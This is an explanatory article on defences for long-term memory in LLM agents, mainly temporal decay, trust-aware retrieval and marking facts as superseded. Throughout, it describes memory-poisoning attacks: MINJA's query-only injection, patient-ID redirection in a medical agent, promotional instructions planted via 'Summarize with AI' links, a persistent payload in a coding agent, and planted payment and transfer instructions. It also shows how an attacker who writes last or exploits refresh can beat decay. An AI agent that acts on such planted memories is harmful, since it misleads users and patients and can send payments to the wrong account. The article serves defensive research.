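# Temporal decay and trust-aware retrieval as defences for long-term agent memory

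## How agent memory works, goes stale and is poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks for a user, usually by calling tools such as a web browser or a database. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers often give the agent a long-term memory, which is text stored outside the model that the agent can retrieve in later sessions. The agent can then recall a user's preference from last month or reuse a method that worked before. But it can also act on an entry that is out of date or that an attacker planted.

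Temporal decay and trust-aware retrieval are two defences against such entries. Temporal decay lowers an entry's weight or trust as it ages. Trust-aware retrieval chooses entries by trust as well as by similarity to the current task, and drops or demotes those with low trust scores. Both act on text already in the store, whereas most defences against malicious input examine text as it arrives.

### From a conversation to an action

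*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as having three parts: a store, a write function that uses the current context to update the store, and a retrieval function that returns a subset of the stored entries for a given query.

Suppose in March a user tells a shopping assistant, "I'm at 12 Mill Lane." For the rest of the session, the sentence stays in the context window, the text that the model processes at one time. When the session closes, the address is lost unless the agent has written it to the store. The agent can save something because the user asks it to, or because the model takes some other text for an instruction. Developers can also use the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions, to have the model save whatever seems important. Many agents compress their history into a summary when the context window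 fills up or the session ends, and some turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Unless it is explicitly told what to save, the model decides what to store. Say this assistant writes a summary at the end of the session and stores the line "User lives at 12 Mill Lane", with the date.

Summarising can change the content. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Summarising can also lose the source of information. A language model processes its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, and Dash and colleagues argue that it cannot reliably distinguish between text from the user and text from a web page.

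In October the user asks the assistant to reorder some coffee. The system now compares the request with the stored entries and fetches the k closest matches, a method with the name top-k retrieval. Many systems compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A typical score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

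score(q, m) = cos(e(q), e(m))

Here q is the query, m is a memory entry and e turns text into its embedding. Other systems use cruder measures. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a medical-records agent that ranks entries by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another. In the basic set-up, the agent fetches at most three entries.

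Neither score has a term for the entry's age or source. An article on DZone, a site for software developers, gives the example of a three-year-old engineering note with obsolete advice on authentication, which can rank as high as this quarter's approved security policy if their embeddings are equally close to the query. The database may well store the date, but plain top-k retrieval doesn't use it.

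The system then pastes the retrieved entries into the context window beside the new request, and the model generates its next action from the combined text, in this case sending the coffee to Mill Lane.

### Stale and injected memories

If the user moved house in June, the Mill Lane entry is a stale memory. It was true when the agent wrote it and became false without any attack. The user may have mentioned the new address in a later session, in which case the store holds both addresses. Both match the request about equally well, so a small difference in wording can determine which one ranks first.

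An injected memory can be wrong from the day it is stored. Suppose the same assistant, while comparing coffee grinders, opens a web page where a competitor falsely claims that one manufacturer recalled all its machines. The assistant stores the claim as a useful fact, and a month later, when the user asks for a gift idea, it steers the user away from that manufacturer. The false claim was among the newest entries in the store when it arrived, so age is rather poor evidence of whether a claim was planted, even though it is good evidence of whether an address is out of date.

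*MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, has separate categories for the two underlying faults. Provenance is the record of which channel or source an entry came from, and a provenance failure occurs when an agent treats an entry from a low-authority source as authoritative, even if the entry is accurate. An update failure occurs when a correction or deletion does not take effect. A trust score does not establish whether an entry is accurate, because a memory from an untrusted channel may be correct and one from a trusted channel may be wrong, as Karunanidhi points out in *Utility Under Attack* (2026).

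Injected memories also vary in how easy they are to detect. Some contain an instruction, such as a command to always recommend a certain product, and can be recognised by their wording. Others are plain statements. In one of Karunanidhi's test cases, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the injected entry records a short, friendly exchange in which the assistant gives the number as 15. Only the number distinguishes this entry from a genuine one, so a filter could detect it only if it already had the correct number.

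Malicious text on a web page can affect an agent without long-term memory only while it is in the context window, and its influence ends with the session. If the agent has long-term memory, a single successful write is enough, because any later query that resembles the stored claim can retrieve it, even after the original page has disappeared. Lin and colleagues trace such a chain from a manipulated page, through a stored summary, to a tool call days or weeks later in an unrelated task. A monitor that examines one session at a time will find an ordinary-looking note in the earlier session and an odd decision in the later one, with nothing to connect them.

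### What the attacker can do

Most of the research assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can cause writes but cannot edit the store. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who controls some web page, document, email or tool output that the agent will process. The outsider cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt or pose as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. Karunanidhi's attacker is slightly stronger and knows which questions the agent is likely to get, so the planted text can match their phrasing, a real advantage against a system that ranks by similarity. Karunanidhi also assumes that attackers cannot raise the trust level of their own writes. The defence depends heavily on this assumption, since a trust score is little use if the attacker can set it.

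In other studies the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory many people share. The best-known example is MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), published by Dong and colleagues in 2025. It prompted much of the later work on defences. MINJA needs only queries, whereas earlier attacks such as AgentPoison assumed direct access to the memory store. The attacker sends the agent requests that look normal but include plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion. The agent follows the reasoning, answers, and stores the exchange as an example. Over several queries the attacker shortens the added text while keeping the false association, so the final record is brief and hard to spot in an audit. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and copies its reasoning.

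Sunil and colleagues worked with the medical version of the attack, in which the false association redirects one patient's identifier to another's. A clinician who asks how long a patient stayed in intensive care then receives the figure for someone else. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the malicious record entered the agent's memory in over 95% of attempts, and on most datasets the agent went on to produce the wrong output in over 70%. Both figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker, with little or no legitimate memory to compete with the malicious record.

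### Evidence from products in use

Companies already try this on ordinary people, mostly for advertising. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to plant a promotional instruction in an assistant's memory. The links typically sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks it to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance. Anyone can download ready-made code for such buttons.

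These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its Copilot assistant. Because the user clicks the link, the text reaches the assistant as the user's own message. This falls outside the threat model of Dash and colleagues, whose attacker cannot use the user's channel. A system that assigned trust only by channel would presumably give the planted instruction a high score.

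Researchers at Cisco found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could pick up a malicious payload when a developer copied a code repository and approved installing a routine dependency. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that the payload entered the system prompt through the agent's persistent memory and survived across projects and reboots. Anthropic closed that path by removing user memories from the system prompt. The attack was a demonstration, with no reported victims.

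OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes the problem in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, as ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning" (OWASP, 2025). Velida, in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's guidelines and checks a home-made health-tracking agent against them. Developers should "expire unverified memory to limit poison persistence", attach trust scores to entries in shared stores, and "decay low-trust entries over time". An agent should use a high-impact memory only if there are two separate grounds for doing so, such as a provenance score and a human-verified tag. OWASP also recommends recording provenance on every write. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) proposes the same remedy for coding agents and acknowledges OWASP's recommendation.

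The guidelines, as Velida quotes them, don't specify a decay rate or a trust threshold, so developers have to choose both. Velida's own agent had no expiry date on stored conversations and no trust scores.

### Measuring an attack

The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's content gets into memory or the retrieved context. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. The two rates can differ greatly, as Sunil and colleagues found when they repeated MINJA with and without legitimate entries in the store.

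| Model | Memory before the attack | Injection success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Relevant legitimate entries | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Relevant legitimate entries | 99.95% | 0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, genuine entries about the same patient outranked the malicious ones, so fewer malicious entries reached the context window. With Llama, almost every injection counted as a success, but none of them worked. Part of this difference may come from how success was defined, because the paper explains the GPT figure in terms of retrieval and the Llama figure in terms of the agent accepting the poisoned query. The experiment was also small, with one pair of patients, 50 variants of the attack, and a starting memory of six entries, two of them about the victim. A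 patient nobody had asked about before would have no genuine entries to outrank the malicious ones.

Definitions of attack success vary more widely between studies. Dash and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 50% on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, but they count an attack as successful once the memory store contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. That is an injection success rate in the terms used here.

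Neither rate measures how an attack affects the agent's ordinary work. Karunanidhi therefore measures utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy with clean memory. On LongMemEval, a standard benchmark of questions about long chat histories, plain false statements amounting to 1.2% of the stored text cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300, so utility retained was about 35%. Only part of the loss came from the model repeating the false answer. Injected entries can also push genuine evidence out of the top k, leaving the model with too little to answer from, and an attack success rate would not count that as harm. A defence that reduces accuracy by the same proportion with and without an attack leaves utility retained unchanged, so evaluations also need to report clean accuracy.

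### Where the defences act

Before the system stores an entry, a pattern filter can check its text for known attack wording, usually with keywords or regular expressions. The system should also record the entry's date and provenance at this stage and assign a base trust, the score from which any later decay starts. If it doesn't record the source then, retrieval has little basis for judging whether to trust the entry.

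Temporal decay reduces an entry's trust between write time and read time. A system does not have to keep editing its entries, because it can calculate the reduction from the stored date whenever a query arrives. The base trust after this reduction is called the effective trust. Some systems also refresh an entry, resetting or slowing its decay, when a query retrieves it or the agent rewrites it.

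Trust-aware retrieval acts at read time. It ranks entries by similarity, as plain top-k retrieval does, but also removes entries whose effective trust is too low or moves them down the ranking. A pattern filter can run again on the remaining entries, and Microsoft advises developers to check for hidden instructions at this point, before any memory enters the model's context. Sunil and colleagues combine decay, trust filtering and pattern matching in one defence for the medical-records agent. An entry that passes all these checks enters the context window as ordinary text, and whether the agent acts on it depends on the model.

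## How temporal decay lowers the weight of old memories

A simple decay rule halves an entry's trust at a fixed interval, the half-life:

effective trust = base trust × 2^(−age / half-life)

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, uses this formula for the confidence scores of an agent's stored facts, with a default half-life of 30 days. Many papers write the same curve with a decay rate, λ, in place of the half-life:

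effective trust = base trust × e^(−λ × age), where λ = ln 2 / half-life

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, a half-life of 30 days is a rate of about 0.023 per day.

Generative Agents and MemoryBank introduced recency weighting to agent memory in 2023. Generative Agents ranked simulated characters' memories partly by how recent they were, and MemoryBank used a forgetting curve from psychology. Both used recency weighting to improve relevance, whereas Sunil and colleagues use it for security in their defence for the medical-records agent.

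### A 30-day half-life with a cut-off of 0.5

Sunil and colleagues set the threshold for excluding an entry at 0.5 in their tests but give no half-life. With Brady's 30 days, an entry reaches the cut-off at this age:

age at cut-off = half-life × log2(base trust / cut-off)

| Base trust | Effective trust after 10 days | After 20 days | After 30 days | Reaches 0.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 30 days |
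| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 | about 20 days |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.30 | about 8 days |

At this cut-off, no entry can last longer than one half-life, however much the system trusted it at the start. Small differences in base trust greatly change how long an entry lasts when its trust starts near the cut-off. An entry that starts at 0.8 lasts two and a half times as long as one that starts at 0.6. Halving the cut-off to 0.25 adds one half-life to each, so the three entries would last 60, 50 and 38 days. A developer therefore has to choose the cut-off and the half-life together.

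Suppose the shopping assistant that stored the Mill Lane address in March stored a new address in June. By October the old address is about seven half-lives old and has under 1% of its base trust left, while the new one is about four half-lives old and has about 6% left. The cut-off removes both, so the assistant has to ask where to send the coffee. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports a similar result from a synthetic test, in which all of the facts were hidden by day 30. The test used a decay rate of 0.15 per day (a half-life of 4.6 days) and a cut-off of 0.1, with nothing to restore an entry's strength.

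If the system sorts by trust and has no cut-off, the June address ranks above the March one. With equal base trust, it has eight times the weight because the two are three half-lives apart, and that ratio stays the same as both age. So in a system that ranks by similarity multiplied by effective trust, the passage of time alone doesn't reorder stored entries that decay exponentially at the same rate. Time affects retrieval only if there is a cut-off, if entries decay at different rates, or if the system adds age to the score in some other way.

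### Days or interactions

A memory's age can be measured in days or in the number of messages since the agent stored it. Stabile and Zimuel (2026) argue in *DMF* for counting interactions, because decay based on clock time would weaken the agent's memories if a user paused a conversation for an hour, even though no new information had arrived. In their system, an interaction's age is the number of interactions after it, so the same sequence of messages always produces the same memory state.

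The argument for counting turns works well for a conversation and less well for facts about the world. A user who returns after six months may have a new job and a new address, but the turn count won't have changed, so the old ones keep their full weight. Forty turns may also span one afternoon for a heavy user and two months for a light one. Counting turns seems right for deciding whether a remark still bears on the discussion, while wall time seems better for deciding whether an address is still correct, though neither directly measures whether the user has moved.

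### The shape of the curve

Stabile and Zimuel chose exponential decay partly because it has one rate to set and partly because ten turns of decay followed by twenty give the same result as thirty at once. *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory framework that runs in a web browser, relies on this second property when it periodically lowers each fact's stored importance score, applying decay only for the time since the last reduction. Brady's system keeps the stored score unchanged and applies the formula when it reads a fact, so if an operator changes the half-life, the new value applies to every existing fact too.

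A Weibull curve has a second setting, which controls its shape:

weight = e^(−(age / η)^κ)

Here η sets the time scale and κ the shape. With κ = 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. With κ below 1, an entry loses weight quickly at first and then slowly, which would suit a store where most facts go out of date within days and the rest last for years. With κ above 1, an entry's weight stays high for a while and then drops, which would suit facts with a typical lifespan, such as a monthly price list. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts this curve for SSGM, a design proposed as a set of principles rather than working software. SSGM measures age from the last successful retrieval, in turns or hours.

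*FadeMem* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stretched exponential, e^(−λ × age^β), which is the Weibull curve with its constants rearranged. It sorts entries into two layers by importance, a score that combines relevance to the recent context, frequency of use and recency. The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. With λ at 0.1 and age in days, the half-lives are 11.25 and 5.02 days respectively. After one day, an entry in either layer has about 90% of its strength, but after 30 days it has 22% in the long-term layer and 0.3% in the short-term layer.

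Those half-lives assume an importance of zero. FadeMem lowers the decay rate λ as importance rises, and it moves an entry out of the long-term layer once its importance falls below 0.3. Entries in that layer therefore have half-lives longer than 11.25 days.

### Different rates for different facts

*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) compares a user's profession, which may hold for years, with the room for this morning's meeting, which is out of date by the afternoon. No single half-life suits both. A half-life of a few hours drops the meeting room from memory but also loses the profession by the end of the week, while a half-life of a year keeps both.

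Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, set a half-life for each of eleven categories of personal fact. Some of them are:

| Category | Half-life | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 19 days | "Works at Google" becomes "Joined Anthropic" |
| Health | 12 days | Flu resolves, diabetes persists |
| Preferences and habits | 6 days | A liking for pizza gives way to one for sushi |
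| Money and possessions | 5 days | The rent goes up |
| Logistics | 4 days | A flight departs |

A half-life of nineteen days looks very short for a fact about someone's job, which would keep about 11% of its weight after two months. But Mullick and Tüzün subtract the decay from a score that also counts similarity to the query, rather than applying a cut-off, so an old fact can still rank first if no newer one matches as well. In ten of the eleven categories, multiplying the decay rate by anything from a quarter to four barely changed which facts were retrieved.

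Some facts should be weighted by how close their date is, rather than by how long ago they were written. A reminder about an April tax deadline is of little use in January but urgent in the last week of March. Mullick and Tüzün's system raises the weight of such an entry as its date approaches and lets it expire afterwards.

Type-specific rates need something to assign the type, usually a language model. Mullick and Tüzün have the model classify each extracted fact instead of the whole sentence, because a remark such as "I changed my last name while updating my insurance paperwork" is about identity, although half of it concerns an errand. Bhandari and colleagues ask a model for a perishability coefficient, π, between 0 and 1, and for a time horizon, τ:

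utility = base value × e^(−π × age / τ)

Stable knowledge gets a π of about 0.05 and passing details about 0.9, so for the same τ the details decay 18 times as fast. If the model call fails, the system falls back on keywords, and a word like "today" marks the entry as perishable. The system can also revise the rates later. When new information arrives, one model call estimates how the value, π and τ should change, and the system applies the changes to every stored memory similar enough to the new text.

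Stabile and Zimuel tie the decay rate to the entry's own score, which they compute from features such as the density of content words and the number of named entities. An entry that starts at 0.87 has a half-life of 35 turns, and one that starts at 0.18 has a half-life of about 22. If a system did this with trust scores, a high base trust would help an entry twice, because it would start higher and decline more slowly. An error in that score would therefore do more harm.

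### Below the cut-off

Systems differ in what they do with an entry that has decayed too far, and the choice determines whether anyone can undo a mistake. Sunil and colleagues leave it out of the examples they retrieve for a query, and remove old entries with low trust in a separate clean-up step. Wei and colleagues prune entries that fall below a minimum strength or lie dormant too long. Brady's system uses an append-only log, so a fact loses influence but its record remains.

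Stabile and Zimuel move an entry to an archive when its score drops below 0.05. By their formula, an entry that starts at 0.87 reaches that point after about 144 turns, and one that starts at 0.25 after about 53. The archive keeps the raw text and its provenance but discards the score. Later queries search the archive, so an entry can return without its accumulated decay, although other retrieval rules penalise facts that look outdated.

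In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026) also demote entries from a working tier to a searchable archive. Their first version searched the archive only when the working tier had no convincing match. After testing, they dropped this condition, so the system now searches both tiers for every query. They also left the decay weight out of the ranking because including it made correct answers harder to retrieve. A fact can therefore decay past the threshold and still enter the model's context. That is reasonable for a memory designed for recall, but a developer who wants decay to keep distrusted entries out of the context would need a stricter rule.

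### Refresh

Only some of these systems refresh an entry when a query retrieves it. Edogun and colleagues publish all the constants of their version, so it is easy to follow. Each fact starts with a weight of 1, which declines with the number of conversation turns since its last retrieval:

weight = e^(−λ × turns)

λ = λ0 × e^(−0.15 × k) × (1 − β × C)

The base rate λ0 depends on the type of fact. It is 0 for a "core anchor", such as who the user is, 0.05 for active context, and 0.69 for ephemeral details, which lose half their weight every turn. The zero is a policy decision, as Edogun and colleagues acknowledge, not a measured value. The variable k is the number of past retrievals. The last factor would protect facts about entities with densely connected neighbours, but Edogun and colleagues set β to 0, so it has no effect.

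A fact leaves the working tier when its weight falls below 0.1. Since ln 10 is about 2.303, this takes 2.303 / λ turns. For active context that has never come up in a search, λ is 0.05, so this takes 46 turns. After ten retrievals, the second factor is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, which lowers λ to about 0.011 and increases the time to 206 turns. The 206 turns are counted from the tenth retrieval, because each retrieval also resets the weight to 1.

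The effect of repeated retrieval compounds and has no upper limit. By the same formula, a fact retrieved twenty times lasts about 925 turns. In FadeMem, by contrast, each retrieval closes only part of the gap between the entry's current strength and full strength, and the gain is smaller if the entry has been retrieved often recently.

Refreshing memories on retrieval treats use as a sign of value, but a retrieval shows only that the subject came up. Edogun and colleagues' system can return twenty facts for one query and refreshes all of them, whether or not the answer used them. If the user orders coffee every few weeks, each order retrieves the Mill Lane address and restores it to full weight, so the stale entry never decays for more than a few weeks. *Zengram-Lite* has separate operations for confirming a fact, which raises its confidence, contradicting it, which lowers its confidence,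 and reducing its importance with time. Under that scheme, a successful delivery could count as confirmation without every lookup counting too.

Refresh also means that reading the memory changes it. Edogun and colleagues had to run their benchmark through a read-only wrapper, because otherwise the first 899 questions would have altered the store before the 900th.

### Decay towards uncertainty

Multiplying a score by a shrinking number pushes it towards zero, as though an old fact had become worthless. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, has old facts become uncertain instead. Singh's system, Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute. Without new evidence, the probabilities drift towards a uniform distribution, in which every value is equally likely:

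p_t(v) = r × p_0(v) + (1 − r) / n

Here p_0(v) is the original probability of value v, n is the number of possible values, and r is the share of the original belief that remains, which shrinks exponentially with time.

Singh gives the example of a person's employer, with probabilities of 0.87 for Sarvam AI, 0.08 for Google and 0.05 for unknown. If r halves every 30 days, the probabilities are about 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19 after 30 days, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 after 90 days. Mixing with a uniform distribution never changes the order, so an agent that takes the most likely value will still answer Sarvam AI after a year if nothing else changes the probabilities.

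Suppose someone mentions that the person works at Google, and the system rates the remark as 60% reliable. If the belief that the person works at Sarvam AI is fresh, Bayes' rule raises the probability of Google to only about 21%, and the system still favours Sarvam AI. If that belief is 90 days old, the same remark raises the probability of Google to about 56%, and the system switches its answer to Google. Old beliefs thus remain usable but become easier to overturn, whether the new evidence is right or wrong.

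Nobody has yet shown that the decay method in Nous works better than ordinary decay. Singh tested Nous on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, but the runs never triggered the decay, and Singh notes that the results are not evidence for or against it.

### What age can't tell, and marking facts as superseded

A user's birthplace doesn't change, but a price stored yesterday may already be wrong. Setting a separate decay rate for each type of fact helps with this difference, but not with differences between facts of the same type. One user may keep an address for thirty years while another moves after a month, and the two addresses look alike when the agent stores them.

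Mullick and Tüzün prove that for any fixed rule that scores entries by similarity and age alone, there are two possible histories whose corresponding entries have the same similarity and age but whose correct rankings differ. Suppose the March entry records the user's address as Mill Lane. In one history the June entry reports that the user moved to Oak Street, and in the other that the user's sister did. If the two June entries match the query equally well, the rule has to rank both histories the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. If the two histories are equally likely, it errs at least half the time. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often real stores contain such pairs. But no choice of half-life can fix the error, because the rule has no information about whether one entry replaced the other.

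Some systems store the dates when each fact was true. Zep, a company that sells agent memory, builds on an open-source engine named Graphiti, which links people and things in a graph and attaches four dates to each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system recorded that it had ended. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) uses the database terms for these two timelines, valid time for when a fact was true and transaction time for when the system recorded it. An interval with no end date is still open, and no version is ever physically removed.

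If the user moved on 1 June and told the assistant on 14 June, the Mill Lane entry's validity ends on 1 June and its record ends on 14 June. Searches for the current address skip it from 14 June on. A parcel sent to Mill Lane on 5 June went to the wrong house, but the two timelines show that the assistant used the best information it had. A creation date alone can't support this check. *Time and Space* (2026) notes that in the Generative Agents design, a timestamp is attached to the memory and doesn't specify how long the fact holds. The birthplace entry has an open validity interval and loses no weight with time.

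Supersession, however, works only when the system receives new information. If the user never mentions the move, the Mill Lane interval stays open and the address keeps its full weight. Mullick and Tüzün criticise Zep for having no forgetting mechanism. Decay would lower the address's weight as time passes without new information, but it would do so even if the user had not moved.

The system also has to recognise when a new statement replaces an old one. In Mullick and Tüzün's example, "moved to London" should supersede "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" should not. They label each fact with a subject and an attribute, retire the old value if the contradiction is clear, and keep both if it isn't. Wei and colleagues ask a language model to classify the relation between a new entry and each similar old one, and if the two contradict each other, they weaken the older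 one. In a test with 4,075 planted conflicts, FadeMem chose the right treatment for 87.1% of updates but only 66.2% of contradictions. Implicit conflicts are probably harder still. For example, a user who complains about the ferry to work may have moved to an island without mentioning an address. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, STALE, that specifically tests such conflicts.

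The two methods are easy to combine, and several of these systems use both. Edogun and colleagues mark superseded facts as invalid and reduce the weight of the others over time. When Stabile and Zimuel choose what to move out of active memory, they subtract 0.35 from a superseded entry's score, so they move it out sooner than they would based on age alone.

Deciding which of two conflicting statements to keep is harder. Supersession usually keeps the newer one, which can be false. Lam and colleagues propose the reverse for a protected set of core facts, so that the system rejects any new entry that contradicts them. That would stop a false update, but they warn that such strict checks can also block true updates, such as a user's change of address.

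## What decay does to injected memories

Temporal decay can limit the damage from an injected memory that nobody has noticed because, unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise the entry as malicious. Across 24 agent configurations in *MemSecBench*, malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% the agent later acted on it with the harmful result that the test case specified. When given a neutral clean-up prompt that didn't identify the malicious content, agents neutralised that content and kept every genuine memory they needed in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases.

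### How many times an undetected entry can act

With a base trust of 1.0, a 30-day half-life and a cut-off of 0.5, an injected entry lasts 30 days. If two queries a day match it, the agent uses it about 60 times:

maximum uses = matching queries per day × half-life × log2(base trust / cut-off)

Without decay, the same entry would be retrieved 730 times in the first year and would keep being retrieved after that, so decay removes over nine-tenths of the first year's exposure. With a base trust of 0.6, the entry's limit would be about 16 uses.

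How much decay helps depends on the kind of harm. A false claim about a coffee-grinder company harms the company a little each time the assistant repeats it, so 60 repetitions do far less damage than 730. But a false account number on one large invoice, or one patient's results under another patient's name, can do its damage in one use. Sixty retrievals also give an unreliable attack many chances to work. If the agent acts on the entry in only 5% of retrievals, and each retrieval is independent, there is a 95% chance that it acts at least once. At 1%, the chance is still 45%. With two queries a day, limiting the entry to one retrieval would require a half-life of 12 hours, and almost no genuine memories would last until the next evening.

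An example in *MemSecBench* suits decay well. An attacker puts a payment instruction, marked valid until 30 June, into a supplier's PDF. The agent reads the PDF on 30 May and stores the payment details without the expiry date. On 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. With a 30-day half-life, the entry would have decayed to 0.5 by 29 June and 0.36 by 13 July, so the cut-off would have kept it out of the context window. The agent would still have followed the planted instruction when paying an invoice in mid-June.

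The limit also applies only to a single write, so an attacker who can plant the entry again gets another 30 days. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons could get around the limit this way, since each click can store the instruction again with a new date.

### An attacker who writes last

Uniform decay has a weakness that follows from its formula. Suppose the agent stores a true entry on day 0 and a false one on day 20, both with a base trust of 1.0. The half-life is again 30 days and the cut-off is 0.5.

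| Day | Trust in the true entry | Trust in the false entry | Entries the agent can retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Both |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | The true entry reaches the cut-off |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | Only the false entry |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | The false entry reaches the cut-off |

The false entry's weight stays at 2^(20/30), or about 1.6, times the true one's. Between days 20 and 30, a system that ranks by similarity multiplied by trust ranks the false entry higher unless the true one is about 1.6 times as similar to the query. A false entry with a similarity of 0.56 would outrank a true one with 0.87. From day 30 to day 50, the true entry is gone, so it no longer competes with the false one. At two matching queries a day, 40 of the false entry's 60 uses fall in this second period.

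Without decay, the two entries would have had equal trust throughout, and the true one would have remained available to contradict the false one. Decay therefore shortens the attack but makes it stronger while it lasts. It would favour the true entry in the same way if the false entry came first and a correction arrived 20 days later. If users keep restating the facts that matter, genuine entries will often be the newer ones. A fact that someone states only once, such as an allergy, is more exposed.

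With a lower base trust of 0.63, the false entry would start level with the true entry on day 20, and both would reach the cut-off on day 30. But the system would have to assign that lower trust when the entry arrives, and the entry's age provides no reason to do so.

### Genuine entries as protection

Losing old genuine entries matters because they seem to be a good defence themselves. In Sunil and colleagues' repeat of MINJA, starting with six genuine entries instead of an empty store cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 62% to 6.67%.

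The attack consisted of two queries, and doubling the number to four made no significant difference. Sunil and colleagues put this down to the agent's use of edit distance, which ranks entries by spelling. The test question contains only the victim's identifier, so genuine entries with only that identifier are closer to it than malicious entries, which redirect it to another patient's and so contain both. Retrieving more entries did make a difference:

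| Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: injection success | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: injection success | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 93.94% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 97.87% | 27.27% |

An agent that retrieves ten entries from a store of six genuine and four malicious ones would fetch the whole store, so ranking would exclude nothing. Attack success was still well below the 62% for an empty store, which suggests that correct examples also help when they appear alongside malicious ones in the context window. However, the empty-store test used only two attack queries.

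It seems to follow that decay could remove this protection, though Sunil and colleagues didn't test this. If the six genuine entries were 31 days old when the attack began, a 30-day half-life with a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude all of them. Retrieval would then work as if the store had been empty. A hospital's agent would keep adding entries about current patients, so the risk would mostly fall on someone readmitted after a couple of months. By contrast, Sunil and colleagues expected attack success to fall over time as old malicious entries lost trust. They call this "self-healing" but report no measurement of it.

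A larger experiment also found that existing memories weaken an attack. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, had an agent carry out ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, each in a new session. They planted one malicious instruction, such as an order to transfer $10 to a certain account, in one tool result and then watched the later sessions. They tested five memory systems, first empty and then with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation already stored.

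The stored conversations, which were unrelated to the tasks, made the attack less effective in all five systems. In A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, the share of later tasks that retrieved the malicious instruction fell from 70% to 38%, and the share in which the agent carried it out fell from 8.2% to 4.7%. In Letta, which combines searchable archives with a block of text that the agent always sees, the share in which the agent carried out the instruction fell from 14.3% to zero. A decay rule that removed these conversations would presumably leave the malicious instruction with less competition for retrieval, but Yang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

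### Refreshed and rewritten entries

The limit of 60 uses holds only if nothing resets the entry's age. If a system restores an entry to full weight whenever a query retrieves it, two matching queries a day keep it above 98% of its original trust indefinitely. An attacker can exploit this by planting an entry that queries often retrieve. Genuine entries that are rarely used keep decaying, so refresh can widen the gap between them and the planted entry.

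*Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) bases decay entirely on use, so elapsed time alone has no effect. Each stored action gets a starting score of 0.75 if it succeeded and 0.30 if it failed. The score falls when the system considers an entry for the context window and leaves it out, and it falls faster with each consecutive miss. Selecting the entry resets the count of misses. Success means only that the action ran. In one example, the agent opens an unofficial copy of a paper that gives a false author. Because the page loaded properly, the false entry starts at 0.75, the same score a correct one would get.

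Dao and colleagues tested the design on 100 long tasks in which 409 of the 1,118 memory entries were poisoned. The attack compromised 99.5% of critical reasoning steps with a plain chronological memory, 63.1% with the tree but no scoring, and 41.9% with the full system. So scores that respond to use reduce the damage, at least within a single task. However, the version without scoring removed both entry scores and branch priorities, so the contribution of decay alone is unclear. With or without scoring, 0.9% of poisoned entries remained eligible for the context window. This rose to 100% when the researchers switched off the component that folds finished branches into summaries and suppresses poor ones. The reported latencies, around a tenth of a millisecond or less, suggest that this part of the study simulated the memory without calling a language model.

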